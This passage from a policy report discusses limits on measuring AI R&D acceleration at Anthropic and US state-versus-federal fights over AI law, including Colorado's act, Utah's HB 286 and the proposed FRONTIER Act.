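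Developers' control of the evidence is a harder problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a law had imposed duties once the pace doubled, a regulator couldn't have told from that range whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

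OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already set their own triggers by pledging particular safeguards for models with particular capabilities. Skladany objects that these pledges don't bind every laboratory, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe enough.

### State and federal law in the United States

American state legislatures have acted fastest on chatbots, and since 2025 they have been defending that role against the federal government. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Across all AI topics, states introduced 1,134 bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the technology trade association CCIA in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

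Congress can override, or *preempt*, state law, but it had not done so for AI by early December 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

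No court had settled that question, but pressure can change a law without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 Act, and in May 2026, before any judgment, the state replaced it with a law based on notices. EPIC said the change removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the Act once under pressure from business, so the lawsuits may not have been the deciding factor in its replacement.

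In February, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to Utah's HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%.

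In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft House bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). But 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would use it in court against other laws too. Fiefia was still arguing against a three-year override at a panel in Washington on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Over three years, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 512-fold if it doubled every four.

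Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would stop states from adding duties on them for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would keep state rules for deployers and users and state protections for minors, so California's right to reach a human agent and New York's limits on chatbots for children would probably survive. Laws like SB 53 would be at risk.

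The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. She has not released the full text. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so the state laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027 will do so before Congress settles anything.

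Industry's case for one national rule is strongest where state rules conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the same panel that some state laws require companies to verify ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so, and that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. CCIA's claim that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is weaker, since nearly all of that sum is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption.

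A federal minimum would leave many of those differences in place, and someone would have to decide which law is more protective. New York's limit on a chatbot's memory, for example, conflicts with Oregon's duty to act on repeated signs of suicidal thinking, though both protect users. The FRONTIER Act would leave both to the states because they protect minors, but judges could have to make the same kind of comparison between two audit rules. A single national rule would avoid such comparisons, but it would also stop states from trying anything stricter until Congress acted again.
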